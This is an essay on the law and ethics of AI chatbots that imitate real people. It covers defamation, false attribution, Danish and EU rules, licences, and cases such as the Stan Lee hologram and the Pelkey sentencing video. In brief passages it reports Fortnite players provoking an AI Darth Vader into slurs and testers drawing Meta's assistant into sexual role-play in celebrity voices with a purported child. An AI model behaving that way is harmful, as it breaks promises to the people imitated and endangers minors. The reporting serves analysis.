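The case closest to the novelist's involved the singer Tom Waits, who had said publicly that musicians should not make commercials and had turned down offers to make them. In 1988 Frito-Lay hired another singer to imitate his gravelly voice in a radio advertisement for corn chips. Waits sued, and a jury awarded him about $2.5 million. In 1992 an appeals court removed $100,000 that duplicated another part of the award and upheld most of the rest.

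Frito-Lay was liable mainly because it had copied a distinctive voice to sell a product, and it would have been liable even if Waits had liked the product. But his recorded views on advertising affected the damages. The court accepted that the advertisement had humiliated him by making him look like a hypocrite, which supported the award for his injured feelings. A living novelist who had spent forty years attacking advertising could make the same argument.

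### Invented quotations

Under defamation law, a living person can generally sue over a false statement that damages their reputation if the publisher was sufficiently at fault. An invented quotation can be such a statement because it is a false claim about what the person said.

The leading American case is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991. The journalist Janet Malcolm had interviewed Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives. Her articles quoted him as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo". Masson said he had never used those words, and they did not appear in more than forty hours of taped interviews.

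The Court distinguished two ways in which an invented quotation can harm someone:

- It can contain a damaging false fact. The living novelist's imitation might say, "I bulked out my jam with turnips," when she did no such thing.
- It can reveal an attitude that the person does not hold, whatever the facts. The imitation might sneer at migrant farm workers, whom she has always defended.

A fidelity rule would prevent something close to the second kind of harm. Whether the sneer is accurate doesn't matter, because the false claim is that she said it.

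Masson was a public figure, so he had to show that Malcolm knew a quotation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court held that deliberately changing someone's words amounts to knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters the meaning. Journalists can therefore tidy grammar and remove hesitations. A fidelity rule that scores claims rather than exact wording is similar.

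The lower court had gone further and protected altered quotations that were a rational interpretation of what the speaker had said. The Supreme Court rejected this because readers take quotation marks to mean they are getting the speaker's own statement, rather than the writer's interpretation of it.

When a model imitating a real person answers a question the person never answered, its answer is at best a rational interpretation of the record. Writing "Her essays suggest she would have distrusted laboratory-grown meat" is legally safer and more honest than writing "I distrust laboratory-grown meat" under her name, because the first is presented as an interpretation and the second looks more like a quotation.

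However, the Court said that context can show readers that a quotation isn't literal. Its examples were docudrama, historical fiction and conversations that a writer openly reconstructs from memory. A page headed "AI novelist" may well provide that context, but a ten-second clip on social media without the heading may not.

Such context also mattered in a later case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The case is only a rough guide to imitation, because ChatGPT was writing about Walters, not as him. The experiments with fake confessions suggest that warnings undo less of the damage than the court assumed.

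Masson himself eventually lost. In 1994 a jury found that Malcolm had not knowingly or recklessly defamed him.

Defamation law covers only some out-of-character answers, because the answer must damage the person's reputation. If the imitation makes the living novelist praise a respectable political party that she has always opposed, most people will not think less of her. An answer that makes someone look better is even harder to challenge. An imitation that makes a bigot sound tolerant misrepresents him, but he would struggle to show that it damaged his reputation.

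American and English law do not recognise defamation of the dead, so a dead novelist's estate could not sue for defamation if an imitation had her confess to poisoning a well. If the imitation named a living neighbour as the poisoner, the neighbour could sue.

### False impressions and false authors

About two-thirds of American states recognise a related claim called *false light*. It applies when someone knowingly or recklessly publicises a false impression of a person that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The impression doesn't have to damage the person's reputation, so false light can cover some answers that defamation doesn't.

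The legal scholar William Prosser, who named the "false light" claim in 1960, traced it back to Lord Byron. In 1816 Byron obtained a court order against a publisher who was advertising inferior poems as his. A living novelist might similarly object to a chatbot that writes sentimental verse and signs it with her name. It is more doubtful that a mild invented opinion would be "highly offensive", as the claim requires. New York, Texas and Florida do not recognise the claim, and elsewhere it normally ends when the person dies.

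British law deals with forged poems more directly. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them. The right lasts for 20 years after death, so the dead novelist's estate could rely on it until 2036.

Two cases suggest how it might apply to imitations. In 1972 the singer Dorothy Squires won damages from the *News of the World* under an earlier version of the law. The newspaper had printed a first-person article about her life as if she had written it, but a journalist had written it after talking to her. The jury awarded £4,300 for libel and £100 for the false attribution.

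The second case involved a parody column, "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary", which the *Evening Standard* published in the 1990s in the style of the politician's famously indiscreet diaries. An introduction named the real author, Peter Bradshaw, and explained that he was imagining what Clark might write. Clark sued and won in 1998. The judge found that a substantial number of readers would think the column was Clark's, because the headline and his photograph were far more prominent than the explanation.

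A website has much the same layout if it puts the novelist's photograph and name above each answer and "AI-generated" in small grey type below. Her estate would still have to persuade a court that a chatbot's answer counts as a literary work. A court would probably accept an essay, but probably not a one-word answer such as "Yes".

Faithful imitation is no defence to false attribution. If a company publishes a model's essay on hedgerows as the novelist's work, the attribution is false even if she would have agreed with the essay completely. The company can publish a ridiculous essay in her style without breaking this law, as long as it makes clear who or what wrote it.

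### German law on misquotation

German law comes closer to protecting faithfulness. Its courts recognise a general right of personality, based on the constitution. In 1980 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this right protects people against invented statements attributed to them that harm their standing as they have chosen to define it. A novelist, for example, can define their standing by building a career on opposing advertising.

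In a related decision on the same day, the court ruled for the novelist Heinrich Böll, whom a television commentator had misquoted. It held that someone who quotes their own interpretation of an ambiguous remark must make clear that they are interpreting it. *Masson* reached a similar result 11 years later, but the German rule supports labelled guesses more strongly because it requires the label.

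In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* advertised the "first interview" with Michael Schumacher, a racing driver who had not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013. It revealed only at the end of the article that a chatbot had generated his answers. The answers were full of gratitude and good wishes and may have resembled what he would say, but he had said none of it. The publisher apologised, dismissed the editor and later paid his family €200,000.

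German courts prohibit only serious distortions of the dead, and the protection weakens as memories of the person fade. In 1971 the Constitutional Court let stand a ban on Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, which has a character based on the dead actor Gustaf Gründgens. A German novelist's estate might be able to stop an imitation that had her support everything she fought against, but probably not one that got a minor opinion wrong.

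### Denmark's proposal

Denmark has proposed protecting everyone's face and voice through its copyright law. According to AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), an unofficial translation of an early draft, nobody could share realistic digital imitations of a person's "personal physical characteristics" without consent. The protection would last for 50 years after death.

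The physical characteristics protected by the Danish draft include appearance, voice and movements, and an imitation must be realistic enough to risk confusing people, according to a commentary on Mondaq, a website for legal articles. A clear label reduces this risk, according to another Mondaq commentary on the draft's parallel protection for performers. A label could therefore help a defendant in Denmark, though it would not under NO FAKES. A text-only chatbot would again fall outside the rule, since opinions and prose style aren't physical characteristics.

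The draft exempts satire, parody and social criticism, but not misinformation that seriously threatens other people's rights or interests. This narrow limit on content would apply to a fake speech that could start a riot, whether or not the real person might have given it.

The government introduced the bill in October 2026. This version has a similar exception for satire, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). On October 8, the bill still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the new year, B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports. In early December, Olson's *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (2026) called the bill a tool that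 individuals could use to get deepfakes taken down under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) argue that copyright is a poor fit for protecting personal identity because it exists to encourage people to create works. A person's face exists without that encouragement. Their objection also helps explain why such a law would do little to keep imitations faithful, because an owner who controls copies can approve unfaithful ones as well as faithful ones.

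### Labels in the EU, India and China

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with lighter requirements for art and satire. The act defines deepfakes as images, audio or video, so the deepfake rule can cover the novelist's synthetic voice but not her typed answers.

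The act separately requires publishers to label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved changes that delay some of the act's deadlines, according to Mladina's *Prepoved globokih ponaredkov s spolno vsebino* (2026), so the starting date depends on the duty.

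These duties concern where an answer came from, as do the AI companies' own rules on impersonation. A chatbot can therefore meet them and still misrepresent the novelist's opinions.

In India, most of the law on imitating real people has come from the courts. In 2024 the Delhi High Court ordered defendants to stop using the actor Jackie Shroff's identity without permission, including in a chatbot. Amended internet rules that took effect in February 2026 require labels on realistic synthetic audio, images and video. Because these rules are aimed at audio and visual content, the legal risk for a text chatbot comes mostly from lawsuits.

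China covers text more fully. Its labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to AI-generated text as well as images, audio and video. Its Civil Code protects names, likenesses and voices, and lets close relatives sue over misuse of a dead person's name or likeness.

The Beijing Internet Court has also ruled on something very like a text imitation. An accounting app let users create AI companions, and many based theirs on a well-known television presenter. They gave the companion his name and picture and supplied lines for it to use in conversation. The company argued that users had supplied the material, but the court found that the app's design and algorithms had encouraged them to do so. It held that the company had violated the presenter's rights to his name, his likeness and his personality as a whole, and it did not require proof that the companion had said anything he would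 not have said.

### When the imitation has permission

These laws suggest that an unauthorised imitation can be illegal even if it is faithful, and that an authorised one rarely has to be faithful. The first point is well supported. Angwin's claims don't depend on the advice being bad, Frito-Lay would have owed Waits money even if he had liked its product, and British law would let the novelist object to an essay she agreed with. The main exceptions are uses that the law allows without permission, such as scholarship and most private use.

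Permission defeats most of the claims described here. Someone who agrees to a statement generally can't sue for defamation over it, and someone who licenses their voice can't object when a company uses it as the licence allows. The dead novelist's permission comes from her heirs, who may know or care little about her opinions.

American advertising law is an exception. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban on deceptive advertising, states in its endorsement guides that an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinions, findings, beliefs or experience. If an advertiser claims that the endorser uses a product, the endorser must have used it.

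This rule applies even when the endorser has signed a contract. Suppose the living novelist licenses her synthetic voice to a fertiliser company, which has it say, "I've used this on my roses for years." If she has no roses, the advertisement is deceptive even with her permission. The same line in the dead novelist's voice would be just as false if the product went on sale in 2020. The rule protects buyers rather than the endorser, but in advertisements it works much like a fidelity rule.

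A company can also create a duty for itself by making promises. The organiser of Stan Lee's avatar said that it would never say anything Lee hadn't said, and customers could reasonably take that as a description of the product. If an imitation sold on such a promise makes things up, customers or regulators may be able to take action against the company for misleading advertising. That risk is much lower for a company that promises only "an AI experience inspired by" a novelist.

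Outside advertising, an authorised imitation can usually say almost anything that other laws allow. A licensed chatbot of the dead novelist could tell readers that she regretted her essays and always voted for a particular party, even if she had privately loathed it. To prevent this, her estate would have to write limits into the licence.

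## Who sets the limits: the person, the estate, the family or the company

An author can write limits on an imitation into a licence while she is alive. After her death, someone else usually has to set them, and may want different things from the imitation than she would have. Estates, families and technology companies have all set such limits since 2023, with mixed results.

### Three promises about Stan Lee

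In September 2025, visitors to L.A. Comic Con paid $15 to talk to a hologram of Stan Lee, the comic-book writer who co-created Spider-Man and the X-Men and died in 2018. Its makers used a large language model and uploaded Lee's writings, interviews and speeches, according to TheWrap's *Stan Lee AI Hologram Debuts at LA Comic Con*. Stan Lee Universe, the company that controls the rights to his name and likeness, authorised the project.

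The people behind the Stan Lee avatar promised it would be faithful, but they described three different rules. The quotations come from TheWrap and Reuters' *AI hologram of Spider-Man creator Stan Lee debuts at L.A. Comic Con*.

| Who made the promise | What he promised | What the rule would block |
|---|---|---|
| Chris DeMoulin, who runs the convention's parent company | It "will never say something that Stan didn't say" | Every new sentence |
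| Bob Sabouni, who runs Lee's legacy programmes | "Not always word for word, but always faithful in spirit, context and intent" | New sentences that misrepresent Lee |
| George Johnson of Mammoth Vision, who described the guardrails | It won't discuss "things that Stan wouldn't have said" | Subjects and opinions that seem unlike Lee |

DeMoulin's rule can't have been literally true, because the avatar greeted fans by name and answered their questions live. A fan who read only that rule would have expected recordings. In his next sentence, DeMoulin said only that the avatar would have no point of view about Marvel that Lee had not expressed, which is much closer to Sabouni's version.

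Ars Technica reported at the time that the avatar also had "content governors" that blocked questions about elections. Few people at a comic convention will mind that. But the filter was probably a general ban rather than a judgement about Lee, who condemned bigotry and racism in his column, *Stan's Soapbox*, in 1968. A broad enough political filter would stop the avatar from repeating what he wrote.

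People who had known Lee tested the avatar before the show. They could catch errors that a programmer would miss, such as a joke he would have told differently. Their approval is limited evidence that the avatar was accurate, since an imitation of Dennett often fooled experts on his work.

### The answer about Jack Kirby

The avatar had a scripted line about Jack Kirby, the artist who drew the early Fantastic Four, Hulk and X-Men comics. Kirby and Lee disagreed for years about who had created the characters. In an interview that The Comics Journal published in 1990, Kirby said he had created them and had never seen Lee write anything. Lee usually praised Kirby's art but maintained that the original ideas were his own.

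Scripting the answer to a question about Kirby can be a careful way to stay faithful to Lee. A model that improvises might invent an apology to Kirby or an insult, and either would spread quickly. A writer who condenses what Lee said about Kirby in interviews will probably do better.

However, the rights holder has reasons to keep the Lee hologram gracious. In 2022 Stan Lee Universe signed a 20-year deal that lets Marvel Studios use his name, voice and likeness, according to The Next Web's *ElevenLabs is bringing Stan Lee back from the dead*. Both companies would be embarrassed if the hologram reopened a quarrel over who created Marvel's characters.

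We can't tell from a courteous answer about Kirby whether its writer cared about accuracy or the brand. Suppose a writer who cared only about accuracy would script a courteous line 80% of the time, and one who cared only about the brand 95% of the time. A courteous line would then favour the brand explanation by a factor of only about 1.2.

The less flattering parts of Stan Lee's record are a better test of whether an avatar stays in character. In a 2007 BBC documentary, Jonathan Ross asked Lee whether Steve Ditko, the artist who first drew Spider-Man, was the character's co-creator. Lee was willing to call him that, but made clear he really thought the creator was the person who had the idea. An avatar that shares credit more generously than Lee did is out of character, even if most fans would like it better.

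Somebody decided that the Kirby question needed a prepared answer, which suggests that the rights holder's interests played some part. The makers could remove most of the doubt by publishing the interviews the answer is based on.

The avatar's answer about the X-Men caused a different kind of argument. When a visitor asked about the comic's link to the civil rights movement, the avatar replied that the movement had inspired it. A fan complained online that this rewrote history, because Lee had said repeatedly that the link came later. Bleeding Cool's *The Stan Lee A.I. Hologram At LA Comic Con* agrees with the fan about the history but defends the avatar because it was repeating Lee's own revision. Lee had told Rolling Stone that the metaphor occurred to him the minute he thought of the X-Men.

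A fidelity rule would allow that answer, although it is probably false and a history teacher would want to correct it. The answer also depends on which version of Lee the avatar imitates. If he had told both stories, the makers had to choose between them, and only the later one flatters him and the comic.

### Who speaks for Lee

Stan Lee Universe, rather than Lee's family, sets the limits in his case. It is a joint venture between two companies, Genius Brands and POW! Entertainment. Lee co-founded POW!, but in May 2018 he sued it for $1 billion, alleging that it had tricked him into signing away the rights to his name and likeness. He dropped the suit two months later and died that November. His daughter then sued POW! herself, but a federal judge dismissed her case in 2020.

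The companies therefore have the legal authority to approve an avatar, but their approval is weak evidence of what Lee would have wanted. He may well have liked the idea. Bleeding Cool's writer thinks he would have loved it, noting that Lee, in his nineties, had his own blood put into collectible comics. But he could still have objected to what the hologram said.

In May 2026 Stan Lee Universe licensed Lee's voice and likeness to ElevenLabs, a synthetic-voice company. Fans can have his voice narrate any book in the company's reading app, according to The Next Web. For a limited time, they could also make pictures and videos of him for personal use, under safety guidelines that ElevenLabs describes as mutually approved. Companies that want to use his likeness commercially have to go through the rights holder.

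These limits mostly concern safety and money, and ElevenLabs' announcement does not repeat the promise never to put words in Lee's mouth. The omission makes sense for an audiobook, because nobody who hears his voice read *Treasure Island* will think he wrote it, but it makes less sense for a video in which a user decides what he does. Although Lee's opinions were the same in both cases, the same rights holder has offered a fairly strict fidelity rule for one product and a much looser arrangement for another.

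### Darth Vader's voice

In May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its online game Fortnite. Google's Gemini model generated his replies, and ElevenLabs' software converted them to speech in the voice of James Earl Jones, the actor who had voiced the character since 1977 and died in 2024. Jones had reportedly signed over the rights to his voice, according to the law firm Proskauer. His family also approved, and said he had wanted fans of all ages to keep experiencing the character.

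Players got Vader to swear and repeat slurs almost immediately. Aftermath's *Fortnite’s AI Darth Vader Has, Predictably, Been A Comedy Of Errors* reports that Epic released a fix within 30 minutes of the problem appearing. Epic also added a parental control to turn off conversations with AI characters, and said that players who kept provoking Vader would be unable to recruit him for the rest of a session. Some players then complained that he had become boring.

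"Vader would never say that" was true of the slurs, but three different standards were involved:

| What Vader says | In character for Vader | Within what Jones lent his voice to | Suitable for Fortnite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens to strangle an incompetent admiral | Yes | Yes, he recorded similar lines | Yes |
| Repeats a racial slur | No | Almost certainly not | No |
| Describes torturing a prisoner in detail | Probably | Doubtful | No |
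| Recommends a hiding place for the end of a match | Not really | His family approved the game | Yes, it is part of his job |

The character's standard belongs to the owners of Star Wars, who can change what Vader would say, for example by having him give tips on hiding. Epic sets the game's standard, which works like a general policy because it would apply equally to any other character. Only the middle standard, the actor's, concerns a real person. If Vader says something vile, he is still a fictional villain, but players hear it in the voice of a man who never agreed to say it.

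Jones also gave permission for something more limited than what Epic built, at least in the uses he lived to see. For the 2022 series *Obi-Wan Kenobi*, the company Respeecher recreated his younger voice with his approval, but writers scripted every line. In Fortnite, a model wrote new lines during conversations, so no writer or relative could read them first. A performer might reasonably agree to one of these uses but not the other.

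On May 19 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract. In the charge, quoted in LeBlanc (2025), *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Complaint Against Epic Games*, the union accused the company of replacing union work with AI-generated voices without notice or bargaining. Other actors had been imitating Jones's Vader in video games for years. The union said it celebrated the right of members and their estates to control replicas, and its charge did not mention the slurs.

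The estate and the union were therefore protecting different people. An AI Vader that always stayed in character would have satisfied Jones's family but still taken work from the other actors. In July 2025 the union's members approved a new video game contract that requires companies to get performers' consent for replicas and tell them how the replicas will be used.

### A brother's statement in court

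Families sometimes write what the imitation says. In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. Before Horcasitas's sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, was struggling to write her own statement to the court. She told NPR that she kept hearing in her head what her brother would say (Michigan Public, 2025). She wrote a script for him, and the family used AI to make a video in which he appeared to deliver it.

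OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him* (2025) reports that ten people spoke in support of Pelkey and that the video came last. The figure in the video first said it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. It told Horcasitas that they could probably have been friends in another life, and that it believed in forgiveness.

The model supplied the face and the voice but not the opinions. The only limit on what it said was Wales's judgement of what her brother would have said, and there is some reason to trust that judgement. The family wanted the maximum sentence, but the judge, Todd Lang, noted that she did not have her brother ask for it. If she had been using him to argue her own case, she would probably have written something harsher.

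Lang said he loved the video and that its forgiveness felt genuine and matched what he had heard about the victim's character that day, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had requested.

The match with the other speakers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wales knew Pelkey and many of the same stories. A script based on her memories would match theirs even if they had all idealised him. Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, told ABC15 that the video put words in Pelkey's mouth when nobody could know what he would have said.

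On appeal, the state and the victims replied that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos that courts see at sentencing, according to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026). Courts do let relatives show home movies and photographs, but a home movie shows something the person did. In this video, the figure called itself "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, in contrast to how the courtroom had portrayed him. This was a claim about disputed facts, and no lawyer could cross-examine Pelkey, who seemed to be making it.

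On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new one. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the judges found the video unreliable and held that Lang had relied on it. They noted that no earlier Arizona case had dealt with an AI depiction of a victim offered this way.

Wales could have told the court, "I believe Chris would have forgiven you," and everyone would have heard the opinion as hers. The same opinion became something closer to testimony when it was presented with her brother's face and voice, despite the disclosure at the start. This fits the experiments in which people kept relying on fake confessions after a warning.

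The ruling also shows why a family's sincere approval isn't always enough. At a memorial service, the same video would have affected mainly people who loved Pelkey and could judge it for themselves, but in court it affected how long another man would spend in prison. Someone in his position can reasonably demand better evidence than even a good guess by a confident relative.

### Meta's celebrity voices

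Living people can set their own limits, but they have to rely on the company to apply them. In 2023 Meta released chatbots that used celebrities' faces but had different names and personalities. The dancer and social media star Charli D'Amelio appeared as "Coco". Fortune (2023) asked Coco for her favourite order at Dunkin, a chain that had paid D'Amelio for years to promote it. Coco replied that she didn't "really do dunkin" because coffee made her jittery.

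Coco was not supposed to be D'Amelio, so the answer formally attributed nothing to her. But users saw D'Amelio's face, and the remark was about a company that was paying her. Checking answers against a list of her sponsors would have prevented it. That check would protect her income rather than her honesty, since it would block the same answer even if she privately hated the company's coffee.

Meta later licensed the voices of several celebrities, including the actors Judi Dench and Kristen Bell and the wrestler John Cena, for its AI assistant. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta had assured the celebrities it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations. The newspaper's testers nevertheless got the assistant to take part in sexual role-play in those voices, even when a user claimed to be a child.

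Meta called the tests manufactured and unrepresentative, but it stopped accounts registered to minors from using the assistant for sexual role-play and restricted explicit audio in the licensed voices.

Two kinds of limit had failed. One was the general limit that no policy should allow sexual role-play with a child in any voice. The other was the promise to the celebrities. Meta had deliberately allowed some romantic and sexual role-play with adults, so the promise added a limit that applied only because the voice belonged to a real person. In that respect it was a fidelity rule, although applying it did not require predicting anyone's opinions. The system broke this rule even though it was about as clear as such a rule can be.

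A celebrity in this position can't see the conversations. Dench could hear her voice read a sample script before she signed, but millions of private chats would follow, and she would learn of a breach only if a user or a journalist told her. A promise about what an imitation will say is therefore much more useful if the contract also gives somebody the right to test the imitation.

### What a licence can specify

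Consent to an imitation can include detailed conditions. A living novelist might let her publisher run a chatbot of her, but what she had agreed to would depend on the wording of the licence.

| Subject of the clause | Vague wording | Wording she might prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | "Suitable subjects" | Farming and my books, but not elections or my neighbours |
| Uses | "Promotional purposes" | Text on the publisher's website, and no advertisements for anything |
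| Questions I never answered | Nothing | Say that I left no opinion, then offer a labelled guess |
| Duration | "In perpetuity" | Until ten years after my death, then delete it |
| Review | "In consultation with the estate" | My editor reads 200 randomly chosen answers every month |
| Withdrawal | Nothing | My sister can have it switched off within two days |

Actors' unions have negotiated some of these terms. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement with the film and television studios requires studios to get a performer's consent to a digital replica and to give a reasonably specific description of its intended use. A studio therefore can't rely on a general permission to use an actor's likeness in anything it makes. California's AB 2602 applies a similar idea to individual contracts.

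Under the same agreement, consent that an actor gave while alive remains valid after death unless the actor limited it. If the actor never consented, the studio must ask whoever represents the estate, or the union if it can't find such a person. As a substitute for the family, the union may know little about the actor's tastes, but it earns nothing from licensing the actor's likeness to an advertiser, and its living members will want the same protection.

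These rules fit films better than chatbots. An actor can read a script before deciding whether to let a replica perform it, but a chatbot's lines don't exist when the actor signs. A chatbot contract therefore has to describe the kinds of answers it forbids, and someone has to decide whether a particular answer is one of them.

A 2024 agreement between SAG-AFTRA and Narrativ, a company that connects advertisers with voice actors, avoids this problem. It requires the performer's consent for every advertisement, so nobody has to predict what the performer would refuse. Per-use approval works for advertisements, which are few and take time to make, but it can't work for live conversation. A publisher could combine the two methods by letting its chatbot answer questions about lambing without approval and getting the novelist's approval before releasing any recording of her voice.

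How long consent lasts and whether it can be withdrawn matter because people may change their minds and the company holding the licence may be sold. Under the union's 2025 video game contract, performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike. This lets them stop a replica that is already in use, which few ordinary licences allow.

People can't withdraw consent after they die, so they need to set an end date or appoint someone to decide while they are alive. The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, restricted commercial use of his likeness for 25 years after his death. His instruction is easy to follow because it requires no judgement about what he would have thought of a particular film. But it doesn't bind strangers who use a video generator. In October 2025 his daughter, Zelda Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him.

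### People who build their own

Some services let living people make an imitation of themselves and choose its limits. In 2024 Meta introduced a tool for Instagram creators to set up an AI version of themselves that answers followers' messages. A creator can list topics for it to avoid, and followers see a label saying that AI wrote the reply.

A person's own list of topics she won't discuss is better evidence than almost anything an estate could produce. If a living novelist lists "elections", nobody has to work out why she kept quiet about them for forty years. The system can also decline in character, because she has now said that she doesn't discuss elections.

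A topic filter still makes mistakes, and she won't think to forbid opinions on subjects that don't exist yet. For those subjects, a general instruction such as "don't guess" may be more useful than a longer list.

HereAfter AI, a service for preserving family memories, takes a stricter approach. It records interviews with people while they are alive, and relatives later ask questions and hear the recorded answers. When it has no suitable recording, it asks them to rephrase or move on. The person has in effect approved every sentence, although the service can still play a recording in reply to the wrong question.

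One weakness of self-built imitations is that people aren't always trying to be accurate. A creator may want an AI version that is more patient than she is and never in a bad mood. If she knowingly chooses this, the result may be unfaithful, but it doesn't misrepresent her against her will. But her followers may believe they are learning what she is like.

### What people say they want after death

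Most people will die without signing anything about imitations, so somebody has to choose a default. In *Digital Cloning of the Dead* (2023), the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki asked American adults about a woman in her twenties who had died in a car accident and whose family and friends wanted a digital version of her. If she had consented, 58% found creating one socially acceptable, compared with 3% if she had said she didn't want it.

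The 55-point gap suggests that people care a great deal about what the dead person wanted. But about four in ten did not accept the digital version even with her consent, and 59% disagreed with the idea of being digitally recreated themselves.

Suppose that 1,000 people die, 590 of them wouldn't have wanted an imitation, and only one person in ten left instructions. If the default lets companies imitate anyone who did not object, they can imitate 531 people who wouldn't have wanted it. If the default requires prior consent, they can't imitate up to 369 people who might have been happy with it. The second mistake affects fewer people, and families who can't have a chatbot still have the dead person's letters.

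Companies have sometimes set limits only after an estate complained. In October 2025, OpenAI paused AI videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in its Sora app after his estate objected to disrespectful depictions. It said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could also ask it to exclude those figures' likenesses. This approach protects people whose heirs watch for misuse, but it is unlikely to help someone like a minor novelist survived only by an elderly niece.

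Iwasaki asked whether an imitation should exist, which is a separate question from what it may say. A grandfather might be glad for his grandchildren to ask a chatbot about his childhood but appalled if it gave them advice on marriage. Nobody can infer that from a signed consent form. To find out, his family has to ask him while he is alive, preferably by showing him a few of the chatbot's answers.

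## Reasons for and against making faithfulness a duty

Suppose a publisher has a valid licence from the late novelist's estate. Its chatbot carries a clear banner, breaks no law and follows the model supplier's general policy. A reader asks about advertising, and the chatbot, speaking as the novelist, replies that advertising has been a blessing to farmers. The publisher has kept every promise it made, so it has done something wrong only if it has a moral duty to be faithful to her, beyond its legal and contractual duties.

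Most of the relevant arguments come from philosophers writing about deepfakes. Some support a duty to be honest or to get permission more than a duty to be faithful, and most are stronger when an answer contradicts the person's record than when the record doesn't cover the question.

### Wronging the person imitated

The best-known argument that a false portrayal wrongs the person in it comes from de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*. It has three premises:

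1. Other people know us largely by our face and voice, so a realistic copy of either affects who they think we are.
2. Treating people as more than tools means respecting their will about how such a copy portrays them.
3. A copy that shows people saying things they would object to being shown saying overrides that will.

If these claims are true, the maker wrongs the person even when nobody's opinion of them changes. De Ruiter holds that a pornographic deepfake would wrong the woman in it even if she were the only one who ever saw it. But the right doesn't let people control everything others say about them, so a critic can still call the novelist a hypocrite.

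The first premise doesn't obviously apply to a chatbot that only types. De Ruiter also discusses "persona plagiarism", an idea from Diakopoulos and Johnson that fits text better. It means crediting someone with words that aren't theirs, the reverse of ordinary plagiarism. Most readers know a novelist only through her writing, so her prose style may identify her as much as an actor's voice identifies him.

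The third premise is the weakest, because what people would object to differs from what they would never say. In 2018 a speech company used a synthetic version of John F. Kennedy's voice to record the speech he was due to give in Dallas on the day he was shot. He had planned to say those words, but he could still have objected to the recording. Conversely, the novelist might have been amused by a chatbot that imitated her praising a rival's bad poems, even though she would never have praised them herself.

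*Deepfakes at face value* argues that a deepfake can be wrong without harming anyone, because it can undermine a person's authority over their identity and how their image is used. If authority is what matters, whether an imitation is acceptable seems to depend only on permission, and a licensed chatbot could be as inaccurate as the novelist allowed.

A defender of the duty can reply that nobody can ask the novelist now, and that permission from her heirs is not permission from her. The best evidence of what she would object to is what she argued for. Someone who attacked advertising for forty years would almost certainly object to being shown praising it. There is no such evidence about bees. The argument therefore supports blocking statements that contradict her views on subjects she cared about, but has little bearing on subjects she never mentioned.

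### Forcing a living person to respond

Imitations can also harm living people by forcing them to deny things. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, use the term "illocutionary harm" for what happens when someone is wrongly forced to say something they would rather not say. They retell a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. Johnson knows that nobody will believe it, but he wants to make the man deny it. A fake video could force a politician into the same kind of denial, and this would harm him even if everyone believed him.

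Even an accurate fake can force a person to address something she has chosen not to discuss. In 2001 a tabloid published real photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend, and for several years she avoided discussing the subject with reporters. Rini and Cohen imagine a deepfake from that time in which she announces that she is a lesbian. The statement would have been true, but the video would have forced her to confirm or deny it. A faithfulness rule would block that video if it considered what she would assert to a particular audience, but not if it considered only her beliefs.

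Rini and Cohen acknowledge that rumours and forged letters can cause the same harm. They reply that deepfakes make this harm much easier to cause, so that jilted lovers and bored teenagers can do what once took a skilled forger.

A more important limit is that nobody can force the dead to respond. If the clip of the late novelist praising fertiliser spreads, reporters will call her niece, who has to defend the opinions of an aunt she may hardly have known. This burdens the niece, but it doesn't show that the clip wrongs the novelist.

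### Whether the dead can be wronged

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because once we die we no longer exist. If he was right, no imitation can harm the late novelist.

Philosophers who believe in posthumous interests usually reply that the interests belonged to the woman while she was alive, although later events can defeat them. Suppose her executor promised her that he would burn her diaries, but sold them after the funeral. Many people would say he had wronged her, and not just broken a useful rule. She also doesn't seem to need to know about a wrong to suffer it, since a friend who mocks her behind her back betrays her even if she never finds out.

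A follower of Epicurus can explain these reactions differently. Living people want to trust that others will respect their wishes after they die, so a society that keeps promises to the dead is better for the living. But this explanation also gives a reason to want faithful imitations. A living novelist may care a great deal about what chatbots will say in her name after her death, and her best guide is how companies treat dead writers now.

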